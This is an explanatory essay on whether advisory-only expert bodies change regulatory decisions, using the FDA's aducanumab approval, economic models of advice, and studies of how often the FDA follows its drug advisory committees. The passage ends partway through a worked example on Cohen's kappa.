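# Do advisory-only technical bodies change regulatory outcomes?

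## Advisory bodies and what counts as influence

Governments that regulate medicines, aircraft, air pollution or new technologies often take advice from specialists who have no power to decide. An advisory-only body gives technical findings or recommendations that no one is legally required to follow. Regulators and legislatures sometimes act against the advice they receive.

### The approval of aducanumab

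On 7 June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may be sold in the country, approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's treatment sold by Biogen as Aduhelm. Seven months earlier the agency had consulted a panel of outside experts, its Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee, and none of the eleven members had endorsed the main evidence for the drug.

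That evidence came from two large trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302, which Biogen stopped in March 2019 because an interim analysis indicated that they would probably fail. The final data then showed slower cognitive decline in Study 302 but not in Study 301. FDA staff and Biogen spent the following year reanalysing the results together, with at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce. The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions. The vote counts below come from *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG).

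| Question to the committee | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, taken alone, strongly support the drug's effectiveness? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, an earlier and smaller trial, add support? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| All things considered, can Study 302 serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

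The FDA then approved the drug through accelerated approval, a route the committee had never discussed. Traditional approval requires proof that a drug helps patients. Accelerated approval, a pathway for serious diseases, requires only an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a marker reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and the company must confirm that benefit in a later trial. For aducanumab, the marker was the amount of amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, in the brain. The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) for the meeting did not mention accelerated approval, and Billy Dunn, who ran the agency's neuroscience office, had told the members that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

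On the day of the approval, Dunn (2021) explained in a memorandum to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, that the agency had returned to the accelerated pathway after the meeting, while weighing the conflict between the two trials. Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, gave the public much the same account in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. Three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

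By a simple count, the advisers lost, because the FDA approved Biogen's drug against their recommendation. But the FDA granted a different kind of approval from the one Biogen had applied for, on different grounds, and required the company to run another trial. Whether the committee influenced these changes is a separate question from whether the FDA followed its recommendation.

### Types of advisory body

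The aducanumab panel is a scientific advisory committee, a group of outside experts who review evidence at an agency's request. The FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020) gives the panel's general function as providing "advice and recommendations to FDA on regulatory issues".

A legislative assessment office studies the effects of technology on behalf of a parliament. The best-known American example, the Office of Technology Assessment, produced about 750 studies and papers for Congress between 1972 and 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. An accident investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), establishes why a crash happened and recommends changes that it cannot impose. A standards institute, such as the US National Institute of Standards and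 Technology (NIST), publishes measurement methods and technical standards for voluntary use.

Government AI evaluators borrow from several of these advisory models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre inside NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both carry out pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates an AI model before its public release.

### Five legal ties

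Bodies of the same type can have quite different legal positions, because the law may specify in detail what happens to their advice or leave it unspecified. Five arrangements are common, ranging from weak to strong.

Ordinary drug approvals in the United States are close to the weak end, where nothing ties the agency's decision to the advice. According to *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023), FDA leaders choose whether to convene a committee, what to ask it and what to do with the answer. (Kesselheim is the member who resigned over aducanumab, which matters more for the paper's proposed reforms than for its description of the law.) But when a drug contains no previously approved active ingredient, the FDA must either refer it to a committee or summarise its reasons for not doing so. Daval and Kesselheim found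 that the summary is often a single sentence.

A duty to consult is a legal requirement to ask for advice before deciding. For example, the FDA must convene a committee before it issues regulations on pharmacy compounding, the mixing of medicines to order. This duty ensures that the agency receives advice, whereas for most drugs the FDA can choose whether to consult a committee. Agencies sometimes resist such requirements. After reviewing aducanumab and 23 other drugs, the HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define circumstances in which an internal council of senior officials would have to advise on an accelerated approval. The FDA disagreed with the recommendation, which was not binding, and the inspector general's office closed it as unimplemented in May 2026.

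A duty to respond requires the recipient of a recommendation to answer it, usually by a deadline, though the answer may be a refusal. The US transport secretary has 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the NTSB, and Daval and Kesselheim note a statutory response requirement for an agricultural research board at the US Department of Agriculture.

A duty to give reasons goes further because the decision-maker must explain any departure from the advice, and a court can review the explanation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has this duty when it sets national air quality standards. It must consult the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, set out the key elements of the committee's recommendations when it proposes a standard, and identify and explain any departure from them. A promise to explain is weaker than a duty. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention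 (CDC) has published a procedure for disagreements with its vaccine advisers that includes a public notice of the director's reasoning. When the director departed from the panel's advice on COVID-19 boosters in 2021, Daval and Kesselheim searched for such a notice and found none.

The strongest tie between advice and regulation is automatic legal effect, where another law attaches a consequence to the advice or its adoption. Under the Affordable Care Act, most private health insurers must cover a vaccine at no charge to the patient if the CDC's advisory panel recommends it and the CDC adopts the recommendation. The panel gives insurers no orders, but its votes can change what they must pay for. Voluntary technical standards can gain legal force in similar ways. Under incorporation by reference, a rule makes a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it. A safe harbour gives legal protection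 to those who follow a named voluntary standard, so a company may ignore the standard but loses the protection if it does.

Lawyers and officials correctly call all five arrangements "non-binding," since someone with authority may still decline the advice. Because the term covers all five, it is little guide to how difficult it is to decline the advice. The FDA could approve aducanumab against its panel's vote and publish whatever explanation it chose, but the EPA would have to write an explanation that could survive a lawsuit if it set an ozone limit against its committee's recommendation.

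### Agreement, influence and outcome

The regulatory outcome is the authority's final decision, such as an approval, limit, rule or law, and does not include the debate before it. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matched the advice. Advice has influence when the authority decides differently from how it would have decided without the advice. Anyone with the files can check agreement, but not influence, because the files do not record that alternative decision.

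A regulator can often agree with its advisory committee without being influenced by it at all. Suppose a regulator approves nine applications in ten without ever opening its committee's letters, and the committee, working separately, also favours nine in ten. If the two sets of judgements are unrelated, they will still match in 82 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In practice both sides read the same trial data, which should raise the match further without either influencing the other. The 88 per cent agreement that Daval and Kesselheim report for FDA drug committees from 2010 to 2021 is therefore compatible with a great deal of influence or with very little.

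The case of hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug for preventing preterm birth, shows why agreement between an agency and its advisers does not establish influence. The drug's confirmatory trial failed in 2019, and a committee then voted 9 to 7 that the FDA should withdraw it. In October 2020 the agency announced that it intended to do so. The manufacturer demanded a hearing, where in October 2022 a second panel voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023. Both votes matched the outcome, but the second endorsed a course the agency had announced two years earlier, so it can hardly have prompted the decision. The first vote may have had some effect, although a 9 to 7 split is a weak recommendation.

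Aducanumab is the reverse case, in which the FDA disagreed with its advisers but their advice may still have influenced it. The evidence is mixed. Dunn's memorandum lists the committee's discussion among the reasons the agency reconsidered its approval pathway. But the House committees, whose staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages of FDA and Biogen documents, reported that the FDA kept considering traditional approval for five months after the vote. By their account, it changed course only when a council of its own experts gave unfavourable feedback on 7 April 2021. The council might have objected anyway, because the agency's statisticians had argued since 2019 that the evidence fell short. But its members also knew that no outside adviser had accepted Study 302 as primary evidence.

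The committee's vote looks influential compared with a yes vote, but much less so compared with no meeting at all. If the committee had voted yes, the FDA would probably have granted traditional approval, which the neuroscience office's clinical lead and the clinical pharmacology office both supported. If the committee had never met, the statisticians would still have objected and the council might still have balked. Any claim about influence has to specify the comparison, and many published claims do not.

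The case also shows how much measured agreement depends on the question asked. The FDA writes the questions, and it never asked this committee about accelerated approval. Daval and Kesselheim classify the decision as a departure from the advice, which fits the vote on Study 302. But five members voted yes and none voted no on the drug's biological effect, the question closest to the eventual grounds for approval.

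Even when advice doesn't change the final decision, it can change the timing, the conditions and the public justification. Daval and Kesselheim found that the FDA took a median of 75 days to approve a drug after a favourable vote, and about 700 days when it eventually approved one that its committee had rejected, though weak applications would probably have been slow anyway. Accelerated approval of aducanumab obliged Biogen to complete a confirmatory trial by August 2029, and if the vote helped to rule out traditional approval, it also helped to create that obligation. (Biogen ended the trial in 2024, when it stopped selling the drug.) The FDA based its case to the committee on slower cognitive decline in Study 302, but the justification it published in June 2021 was based on plaque. Dunn and Cavazzoni both had to acknowledge the vote and explain why they were approving the drug despite it.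 Other decision-makers read such explanations. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in approved or supported studies.

Nobody can observe the decision a regulator would have made without advice, so researchers rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. Theory can identify the conditions under which a regulator would follow advice it is free to ignore, but not whether those conditions held. Agreement counts measure how often decisions match advice, but not why. Causal studies compare similar cases that received different advice, or none. They come closest to estimating influence, though usually for one narrow class of decision. Tracked recommendations show whether the recipient acted and how long it took, though some recipients would have acted anyway. Case histories can use internal documents to establish what officials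 intended before the advice arrived, as the House investigation did, but each covers only one decision. Court and rule-making records contain the agencies' reasons and the judges' views of them, but agencies sometimes compose their reasons after the fact. Tracing a standard into law can prove where the wording of a statute or regulation came from, but not that legislators would have written nothing similar without it.

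## Theories of why a regulator would follow advice it can ignore

A regulator may follow advice it can ignore because its advisers may know something it does not, or because their support may protect it when a decision turns out badly. Economists have mostly studied advice as a source of information, while political scientists have paid more attention to the protection it offers.

### The costless-advice model

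The standard economic model of advice comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker needs and sends a message about it. Sending the message does not itself affect either party's payoff, and the decision-maker cannot check it and need not act on it. Economists call this "cheap talk".

In the textbook version, the true state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, such as the right strictness for a pollution limit, and every value is equally likely. The regulator wants its limit to match the true number, and its loss is the square of the gap between them. The adviser wants a limit that is higher by a fixed amount, b, which economists call the adviser's bias. Bias here does not imply corruption, since an adviser who gives more weight to health than the regulator does would have a positive b. Both sides know b.

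Suppose the adviser wants an action that is higher than the regulator's preferred action by an amount b. If the regulator took every report at face value, the adviser would add b to the truth. The regulator could subtract b from each report, but then the adviser would add more. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example with four possible states (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4) and a b of 3/16. When the true state is 0, the adviser wants an action of 3/16. If the regulator believed the report, an honest report would lead to an action of 0, which is 3/16 too low for the adviser, while a false report of 1/4 would lead to an action only 1/16 too high. The adviser therefore exaggerates, and a regulator who expects this stops believing precise reports.

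Vague reports can be credible even when precise ones are not. If the adviser reports only which range the number falls in, such as "low" or "high", the regulator chooses the middle of that range. The adviser has no reason to misreport if, when the number is at the boundary between two ranges, its preferred action is halfway between the two actions the regulator would take. Because those actions are midpoints, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If N ranges fill the interval from 0 to 1, the shortest has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b, which must be more than zero. So the adviser can credibly send at most N distinct messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

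If b = 0.1, the expression equals 0.4 with N = 2 and 1.2 with N = 3, so the adviser can send only two credible messages. The lower range must be 0.4 shorter than the upper one, which puts the cut at 0.3. The regulator chooses 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high". An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. Without advice, the regulator's best choice is 0.5 and its expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With the two messages the loss falls to 0.031, as Blume, Board and Kawamura calculated in *Noisy talk* (2007).

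One crude signal therefore removes 63 per cent of the loss. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a general formula for the expected loss, 1/(12N²) + (N² − 1)b²/3, which produces the other rows.

| Adviser's bias (b) | Credible messages | Regulator's expected loss | Share of the no-advice loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 84% |
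| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

Once b reaches 0.25, every state produces the same message and advice carries no information. This hurts the adviser too, because its expected loss equals the regulator's plus b². Both would gain if the adviser could commit to telling the truth. The table shows only the best case. For any b, even zero, the regulator might ignore every message, and an adviser who expects that has no reason to send an informative one.

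### Where the limit loosens

The limit applies to one adviser who reports one number, once, and advisers often have more to report. Wolitzky describes a seller who wants to sell one of two products, does not care which, and knows which is better. The buyer can therefore believe the seller's ranking, which in the example raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A panel that always wanted more approvals could likewise be credible about which of two drugs works better. A regulator can also compare reports from two advisers who both know the facts, provided it can respond to disagreement in a way that both would dislike.

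The conflict of interest can also change from one question to the next. In Jain and Roy's model, a company's headquarters asks a regional manager about local conditions after both have seen a public forecast of demand. The manager wants a larger expansion than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, she can credibly make five distinctions after a clear forecast of weak demand but none after a clear forecast of strong demand, although she knows as much in both cases. Jain and Roy apply the same reasoning to government spending agencies, which tend to want bigger budgets most when the economic outlook is good.

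People also seem to be more honest than the model assumes. In laboratory versions of the game, subjects reveal less as interests diverge, but they often reveal more than the theory allows, according to the review of earlier work in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). *Truthful AI Advisors* also tested eight language models as the adviser. Their messages became less informative as b rose, as the theory predicts. But at b = 0.12 they still transmitted an average of 82 per cent of the available information, excluding one model that often broke the required format, while the best credible messages in the theory would transmit 18 per cent. The models mostly reported the true number plus b, so a receiver could recover the true number by subtracting b. Scientists on a public panel also have professional reputations to protect and data that others can check,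 so the table probably overstates the losses for them.

If distrust makes advice less informative, the regulator might do better to let the adviser decide. The adviser would choose its own preferred action every time, and the regulator would lose b², where b is the gap between their preferred actions. At b = 0.1 that is 0.01, about a third of the loss from asking for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) proves more generally that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto is usually worse for the principal than delegating fully. By this reasoning, a regulator gets less information because it is free to ignore advice. An automatic legal effect, such as the insurance coverage that follows a vaccine recommendation, moves the arrangement some way towards delegation.

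### Formal and real authority

The costless-advice model assumes that the adviser already knows the facts and the regulator does not. In practice both must spend time and money to learn the facts, and an overworked agency may not learn much. Aghion and Tirole (1997) model that effort in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over the decision. A subordinate can have real authority without formal authority if the boss knows too little to choose and approves whatever the subordinate proposes.

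In the model, the boss learns the value of every option with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. An informed boss picks the option she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap to some degree and an option she chose blindly could be much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. If an agency could properly investigate 20 per cent of its cases and its advisers 90 per cent, the advisers would control 72 per cent of the decisions. If the agency could investigate 80 per cent, they would control 18 per cent.

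Anything that discourages the boss from investigating gives the subordinate more control. Aghion and Tirole's examples include overload, urgent decisions, and several superiors who must all agree before they intervene. Shared interests also give the subordinate more control, because a boss gains less from checking someone whose goals are close to her own. An adviser who expects the agency to check everything has little reason to work carefully, because the agency will use its own findings anyway. An agency that builds up its own staff may therefore get worse advice from outside. In a related model by Deimen and Szalay, the informed side gets its way whoever holds formal authority.

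This theory implies a modest role for drug panels. The aducanumab panel could offer a fresh judgement of the trial data, but FDA staff already knew those data better than the panel did. An accident investigator who has examined the wreckage has a much larger information advantage over the officials who receive the report.

Doherty (2013), in *Seeking Experts or Agents of Control*, tested whether American agency heads set up expert panels because their career staff lack the necessary knowledge or because the heads distrust the staff's politics and want a check on them. Records of committees created and renewed between 2001 and 2011 strongly supported the first explanation. This fits the idea that advisers gain control where an agency lacks knowledge, but the study does not show whether agencies followed the panels' advice.

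### Advice against a known leaning

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision-maker can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. Myers argued that when advisers recommend something that goes against their known bias, they alert a leader to dangers in a way that neutral advisers cannot.

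A biased adviser can sometimes change a regulator's decision when a more accurate neutral adviser cannot, as an invented example shows. Half of the drugs in some class are effective, and a regulator under pressure from patients will reject a drug only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that the drug does not work. A neutral adviser correctly judges 80 per cent of the drugs that work and 80 per cent of those that do not. A "no" from this adviser makes the regulator only 80 per cent sure, so it never changes a decision. An enthusiast endorses 95 per cent of the drugs that work and 60 per cent of those that do not. When the enthusiast says no, the regulator can be 89 per cent sure that the drug does not work (0.40 divided by 0.45), and it rejects the drug, even though the enthusiast misjudges 32.5 per cent of all drugs and the neutral adviser only 20 per cent.

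In the costless-advice model, too, advice that goes against the adviser's known leaning moves the regulator more than advice that fits it. In the example with b = 0.1, where the adviser leans towards strictness, the message "low" moves the regulator's decision from 0.5 to 0.15, while the expected message, "high", moves it only to 0.65.

Calvert concluded that, under certain reasonable circumstances, a rational decision-maker should prefer sources that share its own leaning, even if they are no cheaper and have no other advantage. To an outsider, this preference can look like a wish to hear agreement. The argument works only if the regulator knows which way the adviser leans and the adviser sometimes says no, because the regulator learns nothing from an adviser who endorses everything.

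### Public advice as protection

FDA advisory committees inform the agency, but they also discuss drugs in public, and their votes can change how other people judge the agency's decision. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), traced much of the FDA's power to its reputation. Susan Moffitt examined the connection between reputation and advisory committees in *Promoting Agency Reputation through Public Advice*, an article published the same year.

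The reputational theory is that agencies seek public advice partly to protect themselves from blame. If a drug harms people after approval, an agency whose panel endorsed it can point out that independent experts made the same judgement, while one that overruled its panel faces the blame alone. The FDA acknowledged part of this motive in 2008, when it told the public that an advisory committee "lends credibility to the product review process". According to The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA*, the Institute of Medicine, a US health advisory body, partly blamed the agency's poor public standing on a perceived lack of transparency and accountability. It urged the FDA to use public committees more often, preferably before approving a drug or soon afterwards.

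An agency can defend a decision against critics more easily when its advisory panel supports it than when the panel opposes it. It will therefore overrule the panel only when it prefers its own decision strongly enough to accept the added criticism. Public advice should change the outcome when the agency has a mild preference, but not when it has a strong one. In the aducanumab case, the prospect of criticism was evidently not enough to stop the FDA from overruling its panel.

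Committees can also help an agency's reputation in other ways. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes the argument that public discussion of a drug's risks could improve how doctors prescribe it and spare the agency some later safety actions. Committees can also make a refusal easier to understand. Zhang, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *FDA Advisory Committee Review of Supplemental Indications and Reasons for Non-Approval, 2008-2022*, studied committee discussions of new uses for existing drugs that the FDA did not approve. They concluded that the committees help make the agency's decisions transparent.

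However, an agency may need different advisers for protection from criticism than for information. If it wants a panel with no visible conflicts of interest, it may exclude experts with industry ties, and critics cited by RAPS argue that this would remove many of the best-qualified people.

### Choosing the advisers and the questions

If favourable advice protects an agency, the agency has a reason to arrange for it, and American agencies control much of the advisory process. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee needs a new charter every two years unless another law keeps it in place, and Doherty notes that incoming agency heads can renew, end or restaff many of the committees they inherit. Agency heads had created 446 of the 1,007 federal committees operating in 2010. The FDA can also choose when to consult a panel and what to ask it.

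Members of Congress have long been suspicious of these arrangements. According to a National Academies history, the Fountain Committee, a congressional subcommittee, criticised the FDA for relying too much on its panels and wanted it to depend mainly on its own staff, consulting outsiders only on exceptionally difficult questions. Others worried more about the advisers. *Deliberate Participation* (Moffitt, 2014) quotes a 1972 House report on the danger that special interest groups would use committee seats to promote their private concerns.

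An agency that chooses which cases to send to an advisory panel can have a high rate of agreement with the panel even if the panel changes none of its decisions. For example, if an agency decides 100 applications a year, foresees the 20 on which the panel would object, and consults it only on the other 80, the two will agree every time. Daval and Kesselheim, in their report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, accordingly treat consistency about which issues go to committees, and reliable wording of the questions, as essential to effective independent advice.

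Agencies cannot always predict what their advisers will do, though. The FDA wrote the questions on aducanumab and still lost the most important vote. Doherty's finding that agency heads create panels for their expertise partly counts against the most cynical version of this account, but an agency could create a panel to learn something and still choose its members and questions carefully.

Advisers may also adapt. Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that an institution's structure shapes the strategies of the experts who work in it. An office that answers to politicians of both parties has a reason to avoid taking sides, while a panel whose members serve at the pleasure of one official has a reason to please that official. An adviser's bias can therefore come as much from the terms of the appointment as from the person appointed.

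### Where the predictions differ

| Account | Advice should matter most when | If allies of the regulator replace the advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Costless advice | The adviser knows much more than the regulator and wants nearly the same outcome | More information gets through, provided the allies know as much as the people they replaced |
| Formal and real authority | The regulator lacks time or staff to investigate | The regulator checks less and accepts more recommendations |
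| Advice against a known leaning | The adviser recommends the opposite of what everyone expected | Endorsements carry less weight and objections carry more |
| Reputation | The advice is public and the regulator has only a mild preference | Endorsements give less protection once outsiders notice the change |
| Strategic selection | The regulator has misjudged what its advisers will do | Advice supports what officials already wanted, and decisions change little |

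The costless-advice prediction is hard to apply because allies may know less than the advisers they replace. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modelled a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may at first drop the aligned one, because that keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser with the aligned one. A leader who removes knowledgeable critics may therefore want advice that is easier to believe, rather than automatic approval.

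Under all five accounts, a regulator should agree with its advisers more often once its allies take over the panel, so a higher agreement rate cannot show which account is right. Cases in which officials had announced a position before the change are more useful. If officials then keep to that position, the new advisers probably supplied cover. If they change course on a technical point after hearing from advisers they trust, the advice probably supplied information. The federal government has replaced members of its air-quality and vaccine panels, so researchers can look for both patterns in the rule-making record. If doctors, insurers and judges stop relying on a panel after its members change, its earlier influence probably came partly from its independence, as the reputational account implies.

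## How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

The FDA's drug committees usually vote in public on yes-or-no questions, and the agency later approves or refuses the same drug, so researchers can compare hundreds of votes with the decisions that followed. In the main studies, the FDA agreed with its advisers 78 to 88 per cent of the time. The studies differ more sharply on whether the FDA was stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it disagreed, mostly because researchers waited different lengths of time before recording the agency's decision.

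### How a committee meets and votes

The FDA has 31 standing advisory committees, according to RAPS. Permanent members usually serve for several years, and temporary voting members join particular meetings because of their expertise. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, examined 88 drug meetings and found a median of 15 voters per meeting, about half of them temporary.

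The FDA publishes briefing documents before a meeting, where its staff and the company present their evidence. Members of the public can usually speak too, and did so at 155 of the 161 meetings with votes on new drugs or new uses from 2015 to 2023, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval*. Nearly half of the speakers were patients or their relatives.

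Members then vote at the same time. The FDA recommended this in August 2008 because people who vote in turn may follow earlier voters, even subconsciously, according to *FDA Addresses Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Fiano, 2008). The agency also said it would post each member's vote on its website. It considered secret ballots unsuitable because it thought the public should be able to see which adviser holds each opinion.

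The questions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks its advisory committees vary. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed the minutes of 409 human drug committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. Some committees voted on whether the evidence supported approval, others on whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and a few on whether the agency should delay approval until a trial had finished. At 82 of these meetings, the members discussed matters such as trial design and did not vote on any regulatory action.

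### The main counts

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the FDA's action matched the committee's recommendation in 78 per cent of cases involving drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that the study covered 376 votes, of which 271 were on new products, 78 on new uses for existing products and 27 on safety actions, such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. Audrey Zhang said in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019) that she had often heard people quote a figure above 90 per cent.

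Daval and colleagues counted only votes on human drugs. They excluded tied votes, votes that a later vote had replaced and a few actions they could not classify, which left 298 votes. The FDA had followed 262 of them, or 88 per cent, by November 2022. The rate was almost the same for new drugs (182 of 207), new uses (51 of 57) and safety actions (23 of 26). It was lower for withdrawals of accelerated approval (6 of 8), but eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

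In the 88 meetings that Chaudhry and colleagues studied, the FDA's action within 12 months matched the advisers' recommendation 75 times, or 85 per cent. They counted three tied votes as disagreements; without those, the rate would be 88 per cent (75 of 85).

| Study | Votes compared | Products | Period of the votes | When the researchers checked the FDA's action | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
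| Zhang, Schwartz and Ross | 376 | Drugs and devices | 2008–2015 | Within one year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 298 | Human drugs | 2010–2021 | By 30 November 2022 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88 | Human drugs | 2017–2021 | Within one year | 85% |

All three teams had to reduce each meeting to one yes or no. When a committee answered several questions, Daval and colleagues treated a vote in favour on any one of them as a positive recommendation. They also could not check whether the FDA had approved a new drug for the use the committee had in mind, because many voting questions did not specify a use. An approval for a much broader use than the committee wanted would count as agreement. Zhang and her co-authors chose one question per meeting, and she told Brennan that this misses the hesitation members sometimes express along with their votes.

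The results for safety votes depend heavily on study design. In the 2008–2015 data, the FDA departed from 13 of 27 safety votes, and in 12 of those it failed to take the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues found only three disagreements in 26 votes, and in all three the FDA declined to act. They allowed the FDA more time, covered different years and left out devices, so their lower figure does not show that the FDA became more responsive.

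Zhang, Schwartz and Ross also found that the FDA departed from its advisers more often when the committee was divided and when the vote concerned safety. Conflicts of interest among members, the views of public speakers and newspaper coverage in the previous six months made no significant difference. The result on conflicts of interest is weaker than it looks, because few members had conflicts after a 2007 law limited their number.

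There are two possible explanations for why the FDA follows lopsided votes more often than close ones. The FDA may find a 14 to 1 vote harder to overrule than an 8 to 7 vote, which would mean the advisers influence its decisions. But strong trial results also tend to produce both a lopsided vote and an easy decision, which the FDA would have made without the advisers.

Chaudhry and colleagues' data partly test whether the FDA secures agreement by adding sympathetic voters. The majority vote of temporary members matched the FDA's action in 88 per cent of meetings, and that of permanent members in 81 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. When the temporary members disagreed with the agency, they usually wanted the drug on the market and the FDA did not. This gives little support to the idea that the FDA chose temporary members who would agree with it, though voting records cannot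 show why it chose them.

### Why the counts differ on strictness

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross concluded that the FDA was more cautious than its advisers. It was stricter in 62 of the 83 disagreements they found and more lenient in 21. Daval and colleagues concluded that the FDA was more inclined than its advisers to approve drugs. They found 25 disagreements over new drugs, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug its committee had voted against.

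Daval and colleagues also recorded what the FDA had done one year after each vote on a new drug, which allows a direct comparison.

| Vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All votes | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 (73%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |

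(The totals fall because the November 2022 figures leave out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced.)

After one year, the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 73 per cent of the disagreements, close to the 75 per cent that Zhang, Schwartz and Ross had found. By November 2022, it was more lenient in 80 per cent of the disagreements over the same votes.

The method itself causes part of the shift. These counts treat an approval as final, but a drug that the FDA has not approved can still be approved later, so over time drugs can only move from "not approved" to "approved". Each move turns a disagreement into an agreement if the committee voted yes, and an agreement into a disagreement if it voted no. The median delay to approval after a negative vote is about 700 days, well beyond a one-year limit.

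A committee has to judge the evidence in front of it on the day, but the FDA can refuse a product for now and ask the company for more information or another trial. Of the 48 new products that the FDA refused after a favourable vote in the 2008–2015 data, 29 were later approved. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross suggested that the agency needs more certainty than its advisers before it makes any change, whether an approval or a safety action. This would explain why the FDA looked stricter on new products but more lenient on safety, where doing nothing leaves a drug's label unchanged.

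Another reason the 75 per cent figure exaggerates the FDA's caution is that committees recommend approval far more often than refusal. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter after 23 per cent of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19 per cent of unfavourable ones. The two rates are close, but the first applies to more than twice as many votes.

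A one-year limit is better for judging whether the FDA accepted the advice, because the agency and the committee were then looking at much the same evidence. In a vote on a new use for pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, the advisers wanted the FDA to defer its decision until a trial had reported. The FDA waited for the results, as advised, and then approved that use, but a count with a long enough time limit could record the approval as a departure from a negative vote. The FDA did depart from the advice on selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The committee voted 8 to 5 to wait for a larger trial, and the FDA approved the drug in July 2019 before that trial had finished.

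*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) describes a commentary in which the health policy researcher Genevieve Kanter drew a stronger conclusion from the gap between 97 and 67 per cent. ("Adcomm" is short for advisory committee.) She suggested that the FDA was really asking its committees what was preventing a drug from being approved right now. The one-year figures, 85 and 88 per cent, show no such leaning towards approval. Her description may still fit the longer process, in which a committee identifies a weakness, the company addresses it and the FDA approves the drug. A negative vote would then have delayed the approval and improved the evidence for it, but the approval would be counted as a case of the FDA ignoring its advisers.

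The FDA asked advisory committees to reconsider only eight new drugs from 2010 to 2021. Six had received a negative vote the first time. All eight received a positive vote the second time, and the FDA then approved them all.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges agree, corrected for the matches expected by chance. It equals 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The November 2022 figures for new drugs provide an example.

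| | FDA approved | FDA did not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee voted for approval | 142 | 5 | 147 |
| Committee voted against approval | 20 | 40 | 60 |
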